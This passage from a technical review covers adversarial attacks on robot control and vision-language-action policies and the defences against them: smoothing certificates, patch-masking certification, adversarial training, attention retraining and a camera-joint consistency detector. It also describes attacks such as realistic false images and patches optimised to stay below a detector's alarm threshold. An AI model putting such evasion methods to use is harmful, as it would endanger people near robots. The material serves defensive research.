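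The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and alters details, for example by removing a pedestrian. SHIFT-I starts from the false images the policy has already received and builds a consistent imaginary sequence, in which the car is well past the crossing while the real car is still approaching it.

The table shows how DP-DQN performed in Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road. An ordinary agent without any attack scored 34.1.

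| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Image rotated by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

The SHIFT-O images were closer to the true ones (0.999 out of 1 on a common measure of visual similarity) than the PGD images with the larger budget (0.746). Removing one car changes only a few pixels, but it changes them too much for an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to each pixel. The budget therefore excludes some of the least conspicuous and most dangerous changes.

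Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences, but DP-DQN and DMBP both helped against one version, SHIFT-O. In Freeway, an agent protected by DP-DQN scored 21.8 under SHIFT-O, considerably better than the unprotected agent's 1.2. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN gave no benefit, scoring 10.6 against the unprotected agent's 12.2. In a driving simulator, where the score without an attack was 40.3, DMBP raised the score under SHIFT-O from 9.8 to 20.8 but left it at 6.2 under SHIFT-I.

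The PGD attack in the table was weak, and raising its budget fifteenfold did not increase the share of actions it changed. Either the filter removes almost any faint pattern, or the attack lacked a useful gradient. Sun and colleagues do not make clear whether their PGD attack accounted for the denoiser. An attack that handled the denoising steps as *DiffAttack* does might have done more harm within the same budget. SHIFT's success shows that the defences fail against realistic false images, but they may also be vulnerable to faint patterns.

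SHIFT also assumes an attacker who knows the policy and its defences, can see the true images in real time and can replace what the policy receives. Someone with a printed patch cannot do this. But an attacker who controls the video link, as in the telesurgery scenario, could exploit a limit that better filtering cannot remove. Once the pedestrian is missing from the image, no filter can recover them from that image alone. Earlier images may reveal the change made by SHIFT-O, because objects do not normally vanish. SHIFT-I falsifies the earlier images too, so detecting it requires at least one true observation from a source the attacker does not control.

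## Can random noise and averaging give a guarantee?

Adding random noise to sensor readings can give a guarantee, but only against perturbations far smaller than those in most published attacks on robots. The guarantee is a certificate, a proved lower bound on performance for every perturbation within a stated budget. Unlike a test, it also covers attacks within that budget that nobody has invented yet. Printed patches are too large for noise-based certificates to cover. CertVLA, a method from 2026, covers some patches by hiding parts of the image, but what it guarantees is weaker than task success.

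### A guarantee for one image

Randomised smoothing can give any image classifier a certificate. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Unlike a blur, it does not mix neighbouring pixels.

Suppose the classifier returns "cup" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who changes the image by an L2 distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by that distance. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so many copies in the new cloud must still get the label "cup". The share falls furthest if a flat boundary separates "cup" from the other labels and the attacker pushes straight towards it. Even then, it only falls to

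$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. That no other boundary is worse follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests.

The label is safe as long as no other label can overtake it. If the most frequent label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the certified L2 radius is

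$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adapts this formula from work on classifiers by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. For $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is about 0.58.

A change of 0.58 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image is only about 0.4/255 per value, a twentieth of the usual budget of 8/255. The same change concentrated in one pixel could not turn it from black to white. Certifying 8/255 on every value with the same probabilities would require a $\sigma$ of about 5.2, five times the full brightness range, and no classifier could recognise a cup through that much noise.

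Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 95% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.970, which gives a radius of 0.47 at $\sigma=0.25$. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.86, so a hundred times as much computation less than doubles it. The defender usually also has to train the network on noisy images, because an ordinary network would make too many mistakes on them.

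### An attacker who can react

A robot makes hundreds of decisions in one run. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if each decision is certified separately, a certificate that fails at a single step leaves no useful guarantee for the whole run. Certifying every step is also stricter than necessary. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters much less while the ball is far away than when it is about to reach the paddle. An attacker can exploit this by saving most of the perturbation budget for the critical moments.

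The classifier's proof does not apply if we instead treat all the images in a run as one long input. It requires the attack to shift every possible noisy input by the same amount, and an attacker who watches the robot can make the shift depend on the noise. Suppose the noise in the first image happens to make the robot turn left. The attacker sees the turn and perturbs the second image, but would have left it alone if the robot had turned right. The second perturbation therefore depends on the noise in the first image, and it shifts only some of the possible noisy inputs.

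### One budget for the whole run

Kumar and colleagues propose policy smoothing, which certifies the result of the run but allows individual actions to change. At every step, the method adds one new sample of Gaussian noise to the sensor reading, and the robot executes the action that the policy computes from this noisy reading. The method adds almost no computation because it doesn't average anything while the robot runs.

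The attacker gets a single budget $B$ for the whole run and can divide it among the perturbations $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_T$ in any way that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\|\varepsilon_1\|_2^2+\dots+\|\varepsilon_T\|_2^2}\le B.$$

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ when it receives the noise but no attack, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

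This is the same expression as for a single image. The table gives the guaranteed success rate for $\sigma=0.25$.

| Success with noise but no attack | Guaranteed at $B=0.25$ | Guaranteed at $B=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 63% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 80% | 44% | 12% |

The guarantee is weak unless the policy is very reliable under noise. Stronger noise reduces $B/\sigma$ but usually also reduces $p$, so the defender has to balance the two.

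Kumar and colleagues prove the bound by replacing the attacker with simpler ones that are at least as dangerous in the worst case. They first replace an attacker who acts at random with one who always makes the most harmful of the random choices. They then merge the last two perturbations into one at the earlier step. This works because, with Gaussian noise, the worst-case harm depends on a perturbation's size, not its direction. Repeating the merger moves the entire budget into the first reading, where the attacker has no earlier steps to react to, so the ability to react gives no advantage in the worst case.

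Kumar and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task. They construct a one-step game in which the policy receives its reward only if the first noisy sensor value stays below a threshold. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that value lowers the success rate exactly to the bound.

Many tasks have a score instead of success or failure. If a robot scores one point for every step it keeps a pole upright, its expected score is the sum of its chances of still balancing the pole at each step. Suppose a game has three steps and these chances are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. With $B=\sigma$, the guaranteed chances are 0.91, 0.74 and 0.61, so the expected score of 2.84 cannot fall below about 2.26.

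### What policy smoothing certified

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In Cartpole, the policy balances a pole for up to 200 steps using four readings of position and speed. In Mountain Car, it has 999 steps to drive a car to its destination. The other two tasks are a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, and 250 steps of Freeway, both played from greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers ran each smoothed policy 10,000 times without an attack to estimate its normal performance, then calculated the certified scores at 95% confidence.

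On Cartpole and the single round of Pong, the guaranteed score of the smoothed policy was higher than the score an ordinary policy achieved under attack. The attack on the ordinary policy used its budget only at steps where a wrong action would lower the expected reward enough. The smoothed policies performed much better under attack than the certificate guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was too pessimistic for these tasks or their attack on the smoothed policies was too weak.

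The budgets are small for images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of $B=0.5$ spread evenly over 100 Pong images allows a change of about 0.15/255 per pixel. A universal pattern at 8/255 would be more than fifty times larger.

The certificate gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player scores 21 goals. The bound must hold even for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, whereas in Pong a lost round has little effect on the next. The attacker also needs a larger total budget to disturb every round, but this budget grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Suppose a job has 36 similar stages and an attacker can perturb each by $0.25\sigma$, which makes a total budget of $1.5\sigma$. If a policy completes the whole job in 95% of runs without an attack, its guaranteed success rate is 92% when the attacker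 disturbs one stage and 56% when the attacker disturbs them all. The guarantee would be weaker still for a household robot that works all day.

Measuring $p$ precisely is also difficult on a physical robot because it takes many runs. If 50 out of 50 runs succeed, we can be 95% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.94, which guarantees a success rate of 72% at $B=\sigma$. If 10,000 out of 10,000 succeed, the guarantee rises to 99%, but at one minute each, those runs would take about a week without a break. Simulation makes this many runs practical. However, the certificate then applies to the simulated robot, and the physical one may succeed less often even without an attack.

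### Certified perception and a robust controller

Another approach certifies the network's measurement from the image and leaves the motion to a controller that engineers can prove is stable. Yang and colleagues did this for lane keeping in a car. A network estimates the tyres' cornering stiffness from an image of the road. Cornering stiffness relates the sideways force on a tyre to its slip angle and is lower on a slippery road. The controller receives a range of possible values and selects a speed and steering settings that keep the car stable for every value in that range.

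Some errors are harmless in this arrangement. If the network mistakes a sunny road for a snowy one, the car drives too slowly, but the opposite mistake can cause a crash. Yang and colleagues therefore list the safe labels for each true label. They use the radius formula with $p_B$ as the probability of the most likely *unsafe* label, so a safe runner-up no longer reduces the radius. Suppose the network, under noise with $\sigma=0.25$, labels a road "light rain" in 80% of cases, "heavy rain" in 17% and "sunny" in 3%. The ordinary radius is 0.22, because "heavy rain" is the runner-up. Since "heavy rain" is a safe mistake, $p_B$ becomes the 3% for "sunny", and the radius rises to 0.34.

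They tested the method on images from the driving simulator Carla and on two sets of road photographs, RTK and RobotCar. The table shows how unstable the car was when an attack made the road look less slippery than it was. Zero means stable, and the last column gives the best result among three noise levels.

| Images | No attack | Attack, no smoothing | Attack, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
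| Carla | 0 | 200 | 6.4 |
| RTK | 0 | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| RobotCar | 0 | 61.5 | 6.8 |

Smoothing removed most of the instability on Carla and RobotCar but only half of it on RTK. The certified L2 radii ranged from about 0.6 to 2.3, and the remaining instability presumably comes from images where the attack was larger than the certified radius.

In another version, the network estimates the stiffness directly as a number. The defender takes the median of the estimates from many noisy copies, because an attack of L2 size $\varepsilon$ can move the median only to somewhere between two percentiles of the unattacked estimates:

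$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma).$$

For $\varepsilon=\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. A larger budget widens the range, and the controller then slows the car down, in the extreme case to a stop. With this version, the instability under attack was zero on all three sets of images, compared with 200 without smoothing. The attack barely changed the car's speed, but this version was slow to begin with, at 16 to 17 on the study's speed scale compared with 28 to 29 for the version that used labels.

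The guarantee holds only if the estimate from the unattacked image is within a known distance of the true stiffness, which smoothing cannot ensure. The controller must also get the car's position in the lane from another source, because the certificate covers only the slipperiness of the road. This approach is hard to apply to a visuomotor policy, which outputs the motion itself, so there is no separate controller to allow for the uncertainty.

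### When the average is a bad action

The obvious way to smooth a visuomotor policy is to run it on many noisy copies of the image and average the resulting actions. This can fail even without an attack, as it did when averaging the demonstrations steered the arm into the cup. If the policy turns 30 degrees left of an obstacle for half of the noisy copies and 30 degrees right for the other half, the averaged action sends the robot straight into the obstacle.

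Using the median does not solve the problem. With an attack budget of only a tenth of $\sigma$, the certificate places the median between the 46th and 54th percentiles. One of these percentiles is 30 degrees left and the other is 30 degrees right, so the certified range includes the action that causes the collision. Policy smoothing avoids this failure because the robot executes an action computed from a single noisy copy.

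Patil and colleagues tested averaging on their cloned policies. For each decision, they ran the policy on 100 noisy copies of its input and averaged the actions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on Lift and 0.05 on Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block. The attacker computed a new perturbation for every image, with an L-infinity budget of 16/256. The table shows success rates for Lift and scores out of 1 for Push-T, with and without the defence.

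| Policy | Lift under attack | Push-T under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 48% → 52% | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0% → 0% | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 21% → 50% | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Diffusion policy | 25% → 98% | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| VQ-BET | 8% → 66% | 0.10 → 0.10 |

Averaging almost completely protected the diffusion policy on Lift but gave it no useful protection on Push-T. Patil and colleagues suggest that this is because Push-T often has several good actions, and their average lies between them. That is plausible, but the noise on Push-T was also only half as strong, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference. Without an attack, averaging reduced most policies' performance only slightly. The largest drops were for implicit behaviour cloning on Lift, from 95% to 80%, and LSTM-GMM on Push-T, from 0.66 to 0.54.

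None of these improvements is a guarantee. The attack on a single 84 by 84 colour image can reach an L2 size of about 9, but noise of 0.1 would certify a radius of only 0.23, even for a classifier that was right on 99% of the noisy copies. Patil and colleagues also do not describe using EOT, so the success on Lift might not hold against an adaptive attack.

Each decision requires 100 runs of the policy. At 20 milliseconds per run, they would take two seconds if done one after another. A diffusion policy that uses 100 denoising steps would need 10,000 passes through its denoising network for each decision. A graphics processor can do many runs at the same time, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

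### Masks instead of noise

No realistic amount of noise would certify a policy against a patch, because a patch can use the full brightness range. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relies on the patch's limited area instead. A mask that covers the whole patch removes the attacker's influence on the image. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the method tries many mask positions and checks whether the policy's actions agree.

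The masks have to be large enough and close enough together that one of them covers any possible patch. For patches up to $P$ pixels wide and high, and masks of side $M$ placed $s$ pixels apart, this requires

$$P\le M-s+1 .$$

To cover every 38-pixel square in a 224 by 224 image, the defender can use 25 masks with sides of 75 pixels, placed 38 pixels apart. With 64 masks, sides of 61 pixels are enough. The smaller masks each hide less of the scene, but the policy has to run more times.

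At each decision, CertVLA covers one part of the image with a mask and computes an action. It then adds a second mask and recomputes the action for each position of that mask. If all the new actions are close enough to the first one, the robot executes the first action, and the decision counts as certified. Otherwise, CertVLA moves the first mask and repeats the check. If no position of the first mask passes, the robot executes the action that came closest to passing, without a certificate.

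The proof starts from the fact that, whatever the first mask covers, one of the second masks must cover the patch. The image with both masks is then identical to what it would be without the attack, so the action computed from it is unaffected. The robot's chosen action has passed a comparison with that action, so the two must be close. This holds for any pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows the defence and moves the patch between decisions.

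Hiding different parts of a scene changes the action by different amounts, so the threshold for "close enough" depends on the pair of masks. Lu and colleagues measure how much the action changes for each pair in unattacked runs and take the 95th percentile. They multiply these percentiles by a common factor $\tau$, chosen so that a new unattacked run passes at every decision with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the calibration guarantees only that at least half of unattacked runs will pass. A lower $\alpha$ would let more runs pass, but it would also allow larger differences between the actions.

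In a certified run, therefore, every executed action was close to an action that the same policy computes with the patch hidden. This guarantees task success only if every run with such actions succeeds, and some may not. The masks may hide the cup as well as the patch, so the action computed with the patch hidden may itself be wrong. Small differences between the two actions can also add up in the control loop. In the earlier example of an arm that corrects a fifth of its distance from the target at every step, a constant action error of 1 millimetre per step leaves the arm 5 millimetres off. In the unstable example, the same error leaves the arm 50 millimetres off.

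The certificate covers a single connected region that fits into the stated square in each protected camera view. It does not cover a faint pattern over the whole image, false lighting, or two patches in opposite corners. A textured object is covered only while its visible part fits into the square, and it fills more of a wrist camera's image as the arm approaches. Lu and colleagues used a limit of 38 pixels in one series of tests. In a 224 by 224 image, that limit would exclude the 50-pixel patches that Xu and colleagues used against OpenVLA and the 42-pixel patches that Wang and colleagues used in their filter tests. The defender can certify against larger patches, but success and certification rates fell as the limit rose.

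Lu and colleagues do not report how long the method takes, but the number of policy runs can be worked out from their algorithm. With $K$ masks, each decision takes between $K+2$ and $K^2+K+1$ runs, or 66 to 4,161 runs for 64 masks. At 50 milliseconds per run, one after another, a decision would take between 3.3 seconds and almost three and a half minutes. The algorithm stops checking a first mask as soon as one comparison fails, so most decisions should stay well below the maximum. Storing the results would save nearly half the runs in the worst case, because the order of the two masks does not change the image.

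The table shows average results on the four groups of LIBERO tasks. "Success" is the share of attacked runs in which the defended policy completed the task, and "certified" is the share that also passed the check at every decision. Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned OpenVLA on masked images.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
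| OpenVLA | 94% | 83% | 70% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 77% |
| π0 | 84% | 62% | 84% | 63% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 77% | 95% | 89% |

On a physical robot arm with π0.5, a patch reduced success from nine of ten trials to four. With CertVLA, the robot succeeded in six trials, of which three were certified.

The certified rates are not lower bounds on success under every attack, because an attacker could try to make the check fail, and the robot would then act without a certificate. When the first mask covers the patch, the actions compared in that round are the same as without the attack, so the round passes if it would have passed on the clean image. But the calibration requires only one position of the first mask to pass on a clean image, so an attacker who knows the defence can put the patch where the mask that covers it would fail.

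## What protects a policy better than a filter alone?

VLAGuard and visual-proprioceptive consistency have restored far more of a policy's success under patch attacks than blurring or compressing the whole image has. VLAGuard retrains the visual encoder so that a patch no longer captures the policy's attention. Visual-proprioceptive consistency compares the camera image with joint-sensor readings, which a patch cannot alter. Earlier training against attacks often made robots worse at their normal tasks.

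### Training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training minimises a policy's loss on the most harmful inputs within a budget, instead of on the recorded inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is a recorded input and $y_i$ is the correct action. At each training step, an attack such as projected gradient descent searches for the input $\tilde x$ near $x_i$ that causes the largest error, and the training then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation, but the finished policy runs as fast as before.

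For a linear policy with squared error and an L-infinity budget, the worst-case loss is

$$\Big(|w\cdot x-y|+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2 .$$

The second term makes the policy ignore weak cues. Suppose a pixel is 6 levels brighter or darker than the background, depending on where a cup stands, and the correct output equals this difference. With a weight of 1 on that pixel, the policy is right on clean images but off by 8 under an attack with a budget of 8 levels. With a weight of 0, it is always off by 6, so training sets the weight to 0 to minimize the worst-case error. If the difference were 10 levels, training would keep the weight at 1. Adding more pixels that show the same cue does not help, because the attacker can shift all of them together.

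### A robot that follows a person

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial training on a wheeled robot that follows a person at about one metre. An image network recognises the hand gestures that make the robot start or stop following. A second network turns a lidar scan of 541 distances into one of seven movements.

The table shows the results for the gesture network. The last column gives the number of misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven test scenarios.

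| Training budget | Accuracy on clean images | Training accuracy under attack | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | – | 2 |
| 1/255 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

With the larger budget, the network became much worse on clean images and hardly more robust. An accuracy of 32.5% is about what guessing among the three gesture categories would achieve. One likely reason for the poor result is that Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers, which receive features that the earlier layers have already distorted.

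For the lidar network, they replaced the small budget with a safety rule that the robot must never drive forward if something is less than 20 centimetres ahead. They enforced the rule by tracking the lowest and highest value each part of the network could produce, which gives a guarantee for every scan the rule covers. The ordinary network completed all seven test routes, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. Three networks trained with increasingly strict versions of the rule were immune to such attacks but completed only five, four and none of the routes, respectively.

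Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error affects a single input while the network handles neighbouring inputs correctly. A systematic error affects all inputs, and a conditional error affects one type of situation. The gesture network's mistakes were spread across the scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues interpret them as transient. The lidar networks trained with the two milder rules made conditional errors, failing only while driving forward in situations close to those where the rule forbids it.

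The paper also offers a proof that such training tends to cause conditional errors. But the proof assumes that the loss on ordinary data never falls below the limit the rule enforces, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The robot tests are better evidence, although they cover only seven scenarios and small training sets.

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 networks on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition to find out whether newer methods had solved the problem (*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, 2022). These methods included larger networks, vision transformers and smoother activation functions. In the driving simulator, a vision transformer and a network with 7.7 million parameters both coped better with heavy adversarial training than a network with 440,000 parameters. But no adversarially trained network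 could handle autumn or night scenes, which were absent from the training data. Overall, the loss in clean accuracy was still about ten times as large as the improvement from the newer methods.

The problem has not disappeared with newer policies. In the 2026 telesurgery study, adversarial training cost ACT most of its successes on clean images.

### When training removes a useful cue

*RobustVLA* (2025) reports better results for VLAs trained against 17 perturbations of images, instructions, actions and surroundings. During training, an algorithm estimates which perturbation currently does the most harm and selects it more often, while still occasionally trying the others. Average success across the 17 perturbations rose by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA, but the gains for individual perturbations could differ widely from these averages.

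Training against a perturbation can also teach a policy to ignore information it needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked robots with a coloured spotlight. They searched for the spotlight's most harmful height, width, brightness and colour by running the policy repeatedly, without access to its weights. In simulation, the spotlight cut the success rate of a small open model, SmolVLA, from 58–89% to zero on three groups of tasks.

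Training on images with random changes in colour, brightness and sharpness restored success under the attack to nearly normal, but it also taught the policy to ignore colour. On one group of tasks, which did not require colour, the retrained policy succeeded 90.5% of the time with greyscale images and 89.8% with colour images.

The researchers then had a physical robot pick up a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Their alternative training method, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but leaves the hue unchanged. The table shows SmolVLA's success rate over 80 trials per condition.

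| Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the images | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, hue preserved | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With random hues, 90% of the failures in normal light involved the wrong ball. Preserving the hue avoided this problem and also improved performance when there was no attack. It did not help π0.5 much. π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of trials in normal light, and all its failures involved the wrong ball, so it was apparently choosing a ball at random.

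ChromaGuard samples its lighting changes randomly because searching for the worst one at every training step would take too much computation. Watanabe and colleagues did not test lighting that changes during a run or reacts to the robot. The results therefore show that ChromaGuard works against a fixed spotlight, but not that it is robust to the worst possible lighting.

### Protecting the policy's attention

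Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, retrain only the visual encoder, as Xu and colleagues did, but with a different objective. A frozen copy of the policy processes clean images, while the copy in training processes the same images with a patch. For each part of the action it is about to produce, a VLA distributes its attention over the image tiles. Training reduces the difference between the clean distribution $P^{\text{clean}}$ and the attacked one $P^{\text{patch}}$, averaged over time steps and attention maps:

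$$\text{mean of } D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P^{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P^{\text{patch}}\big).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Additional terms preserve the features, the relationships between tiles relevant to the instruction, and how attention moves from one image to the next.

The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rate on the LIBERO tasks. The attention patch is Yin and Zhang's own attack, which draws the policy's attention to itself.

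| Condition | Original | Xu and colleagues' training | VLAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2% | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Random patch | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| Embedding patch | 100% | 66.8% | 25.7% |
| Attention patch | 100% | 96.6% | 25.9% |

The attention term contributes most of the protection. Without it, the failure rate under the attention patch rose to 87.5%. On a physical arm, with 500 trials per condition, the patch cut average success from 71.6% to 23.0%. Xu and colleagues' training raised success under the patch to 40.6%, and VLAGuard raised it to 67.4%.

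These are the strongest published results for a retrained VLA against patches, but the testing has gaps. Yin and Zhang tested adaptively against the attention patch, recomputing it with full access to the retrained encoder. They do not report doing the same for the older attacks, which have different objectives and might exploit weaknesses that the attention patch does not. The physical trials did not test the retrained policy without a patch, so its normal performance on the real arm is unknown.

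Training an encoder to give patched images the same features as clean ones also carries a risk. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their training patches sometimes cover important objects and that this could harm the encoder. If a patch covers a cup, for example, the encoder is still trained to produce the cup's features. VLAGuard's training could have the same problem.

### Checking the camera against the joints

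A robot's camera and joint sensors provide independent information about where its arm is. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a VLA must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. If a patch disrupts this step, the arm's apparent position in the image should no longer match the joint angles.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (November 2026) uses this mismatch to detect patches. The method calculates the 3D positions of points on the wrist and gripper from the joint angles and the arm's known shape. It then projects those points into the image using the camera's position and lens data, and marks the image tiles where the arm should appear.

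The next step finds where the encoder's features suggest the arm is. From 1,000 clean images per group of tasks, the method learns the typical features of arm tiles and background tiles. For a new image, it compares the features $z_k$ of each tile $k$ with both groups:

$$R_k=d_B(z_k)-d_R(z_k).$$

Here $d_R$ and $d_B$ are squared distances from the typical arm and background features, measured relative to their normal variation. A high $R_k$ means that the tile looks like the arm. The method converts these scores into weights $p_k$ that add up to one, and calculates the mismatch

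$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k p_k\,r_k^2},$$

where $r_k$ is the distance from tile $k$ to the nearest tile where the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the real arm, $D$ is zero. If a patch eight tiles away attracts a tenth of the weight, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1\times 64}$, or about 2.5 tiles.

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the method calculates which pixels contribute most to the mismatch by averaging the gradient over 16 noisy copies of the image. It excludes the arm's expected position, then masks the remaining tiles that contribute most, one at a time, so that the encoder's attention ignores them. It stops when $D$ falls below the threshold or when it reaches a limit on the number of masked tiles.

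The table shows success rates on LIBERO, averaged over the four task groups, with 100 runs per group. UADA is a patch that maximises the error in the policy's actions. UPA-RFAS is the transferable patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, and the phantom arm is a realistic second robot arm added to the image.

| Attack | OpenVLA, without → with defence | π0, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% → 68% | 92% → 92% |
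| VLA-Hijack | 2% → 62% | 21% → 89% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% → 63% | 76% → 92% |
| Embedding patch | 0% → 62% | 82% → 92% |
| UADA | 0% → 64% | not tested |
| Phantom arm | 4% → 60% | 45% → 83% |

On a physical arm, OpenVLA put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The rise from 5 to 16 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference between 16 and 19 could be.

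The method needs no examples of attacks. Its threshold is set so that at most 5% of training images with a harmless patch of random noise trigger an alarm. On clean images, the false alarm rate averaged 1.7% for OpenVLA and 0.9% for π0. At 1.7%, a run of 300 images would contain about five false alarms. Success rates on clean images were unchanged, which suggests that occasionally masking a few tiles does little harm.

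### Why comparing filtered and unfiltered outputs is less reliable

A filter can also serve as a detector. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi developed for image classifiers, runs the network on both the original and the filtered input and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. For a policy $\pi$ and a filter $g$, the test is whether

$$\|\pi(x)-\pi(g(x))\|>\delta .$$

Comparing the policy's outputs with and without the filter works as a way to detect an attack when the filter removes the attack but leaves the correct action unchanged. If a broad patch survives the filter, both outputs may be wrong in the same way, in which case the comparison misses the attack.

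The consistency study compared its method with five detectors that use only images. Deep kNN, for example, raises an alarm if an image's features are far from those of clean images. The table gives the probability, averaged over the four groups of tasks, that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Policy and attack | Feature squeezing | Deep kNN | Consistency check |
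|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 0.932 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| OpenVLA, phantom arm | 0.533 | 0.781 | 0.974 |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| π0, UPA-RFAS | 0.566 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| π0, embedding patch | 0.711 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| π0, phantom arm | 0.621 | 0.713 | 0.950 |

Feature squeezing may have scored low for UPA-RFAS and the embedding patch on π0 partly because neither patch did much harm to π0, leaving little difference in the outputs to detect. But it also detected the phantom arm barely better than chance, even though that attack cut OpenVLA's success to 4%. A realistic arm looks much the same after filtering. Deep kNN was slightly better than the consistency check at detecting the patches against π0, but much worse at detecting the phantom arm.

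### Attacks designed to pass the check

The consistency study tested two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA, both based on UADA. The first, described earlier, is designed to leave the arm's features undisturbed. The second assumes that the attacker knows the whole detection method, and it optimises the patch to cause wrong actions while penalising the mismatch $D$. With a small penalty, the patch remained harmful but easy to detect, while a large penalty let it avoid detection but made it about as harmless as random noise.

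This supports the idea behind the defence, but both attacks started from the same objective and used only one group of tasks. The attacker also only has to keep $D$ below the alarm threshold, rather than minimise it. A stronger test would stop penalising $D$ below that threshold and optimise only for harm.

The defence does not cover attacks that change how the policy perceives objects but not how it perceives the arm. A patch might make a cup appear ten centimetres to the left of its true position, while the camera and joint sensors still give matching positions for the gripper. The study notes this limit and suggests that such attacks would need more knowledge of the task and transfer less easily. An attacker who controls the video link could also alter the cup's pixels and leave the arm's unchanged.

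The method also requires reliable joint sensors and camera calibration. If someone knocks the camera out of place, the arm appears in the wrong part of the image even without an attack. When the camera was shifted by three degrees, this mismatch distinguished shifted from unshifted views with a score of 0.849 for OpenVLA and 0.875 for π0. The mismatch can therefore help detect a displaced camera, but masking parts of the image would not correct the viewpoint, so the robot needs a different response to that fault.

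### Filtering only where it is needed

A filter still has a use if another method decides where to apply it. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, look for areas that hold the policy's attention for a long time, after discounting the places where the arm should be. They then try several local edits, such as covering an area in grey, and score each by

$$J=r+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}.$$

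Here $r$ is the fraction by which attention to the area falls, $\Delta H$ is the reduction in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and $\lambda$ and $s$ limit the influence of $\Delta H$. A different type of edit to the same area must also result in similar attention to the rest of the scene. If no edit passes the checks, the image stays unchanged.

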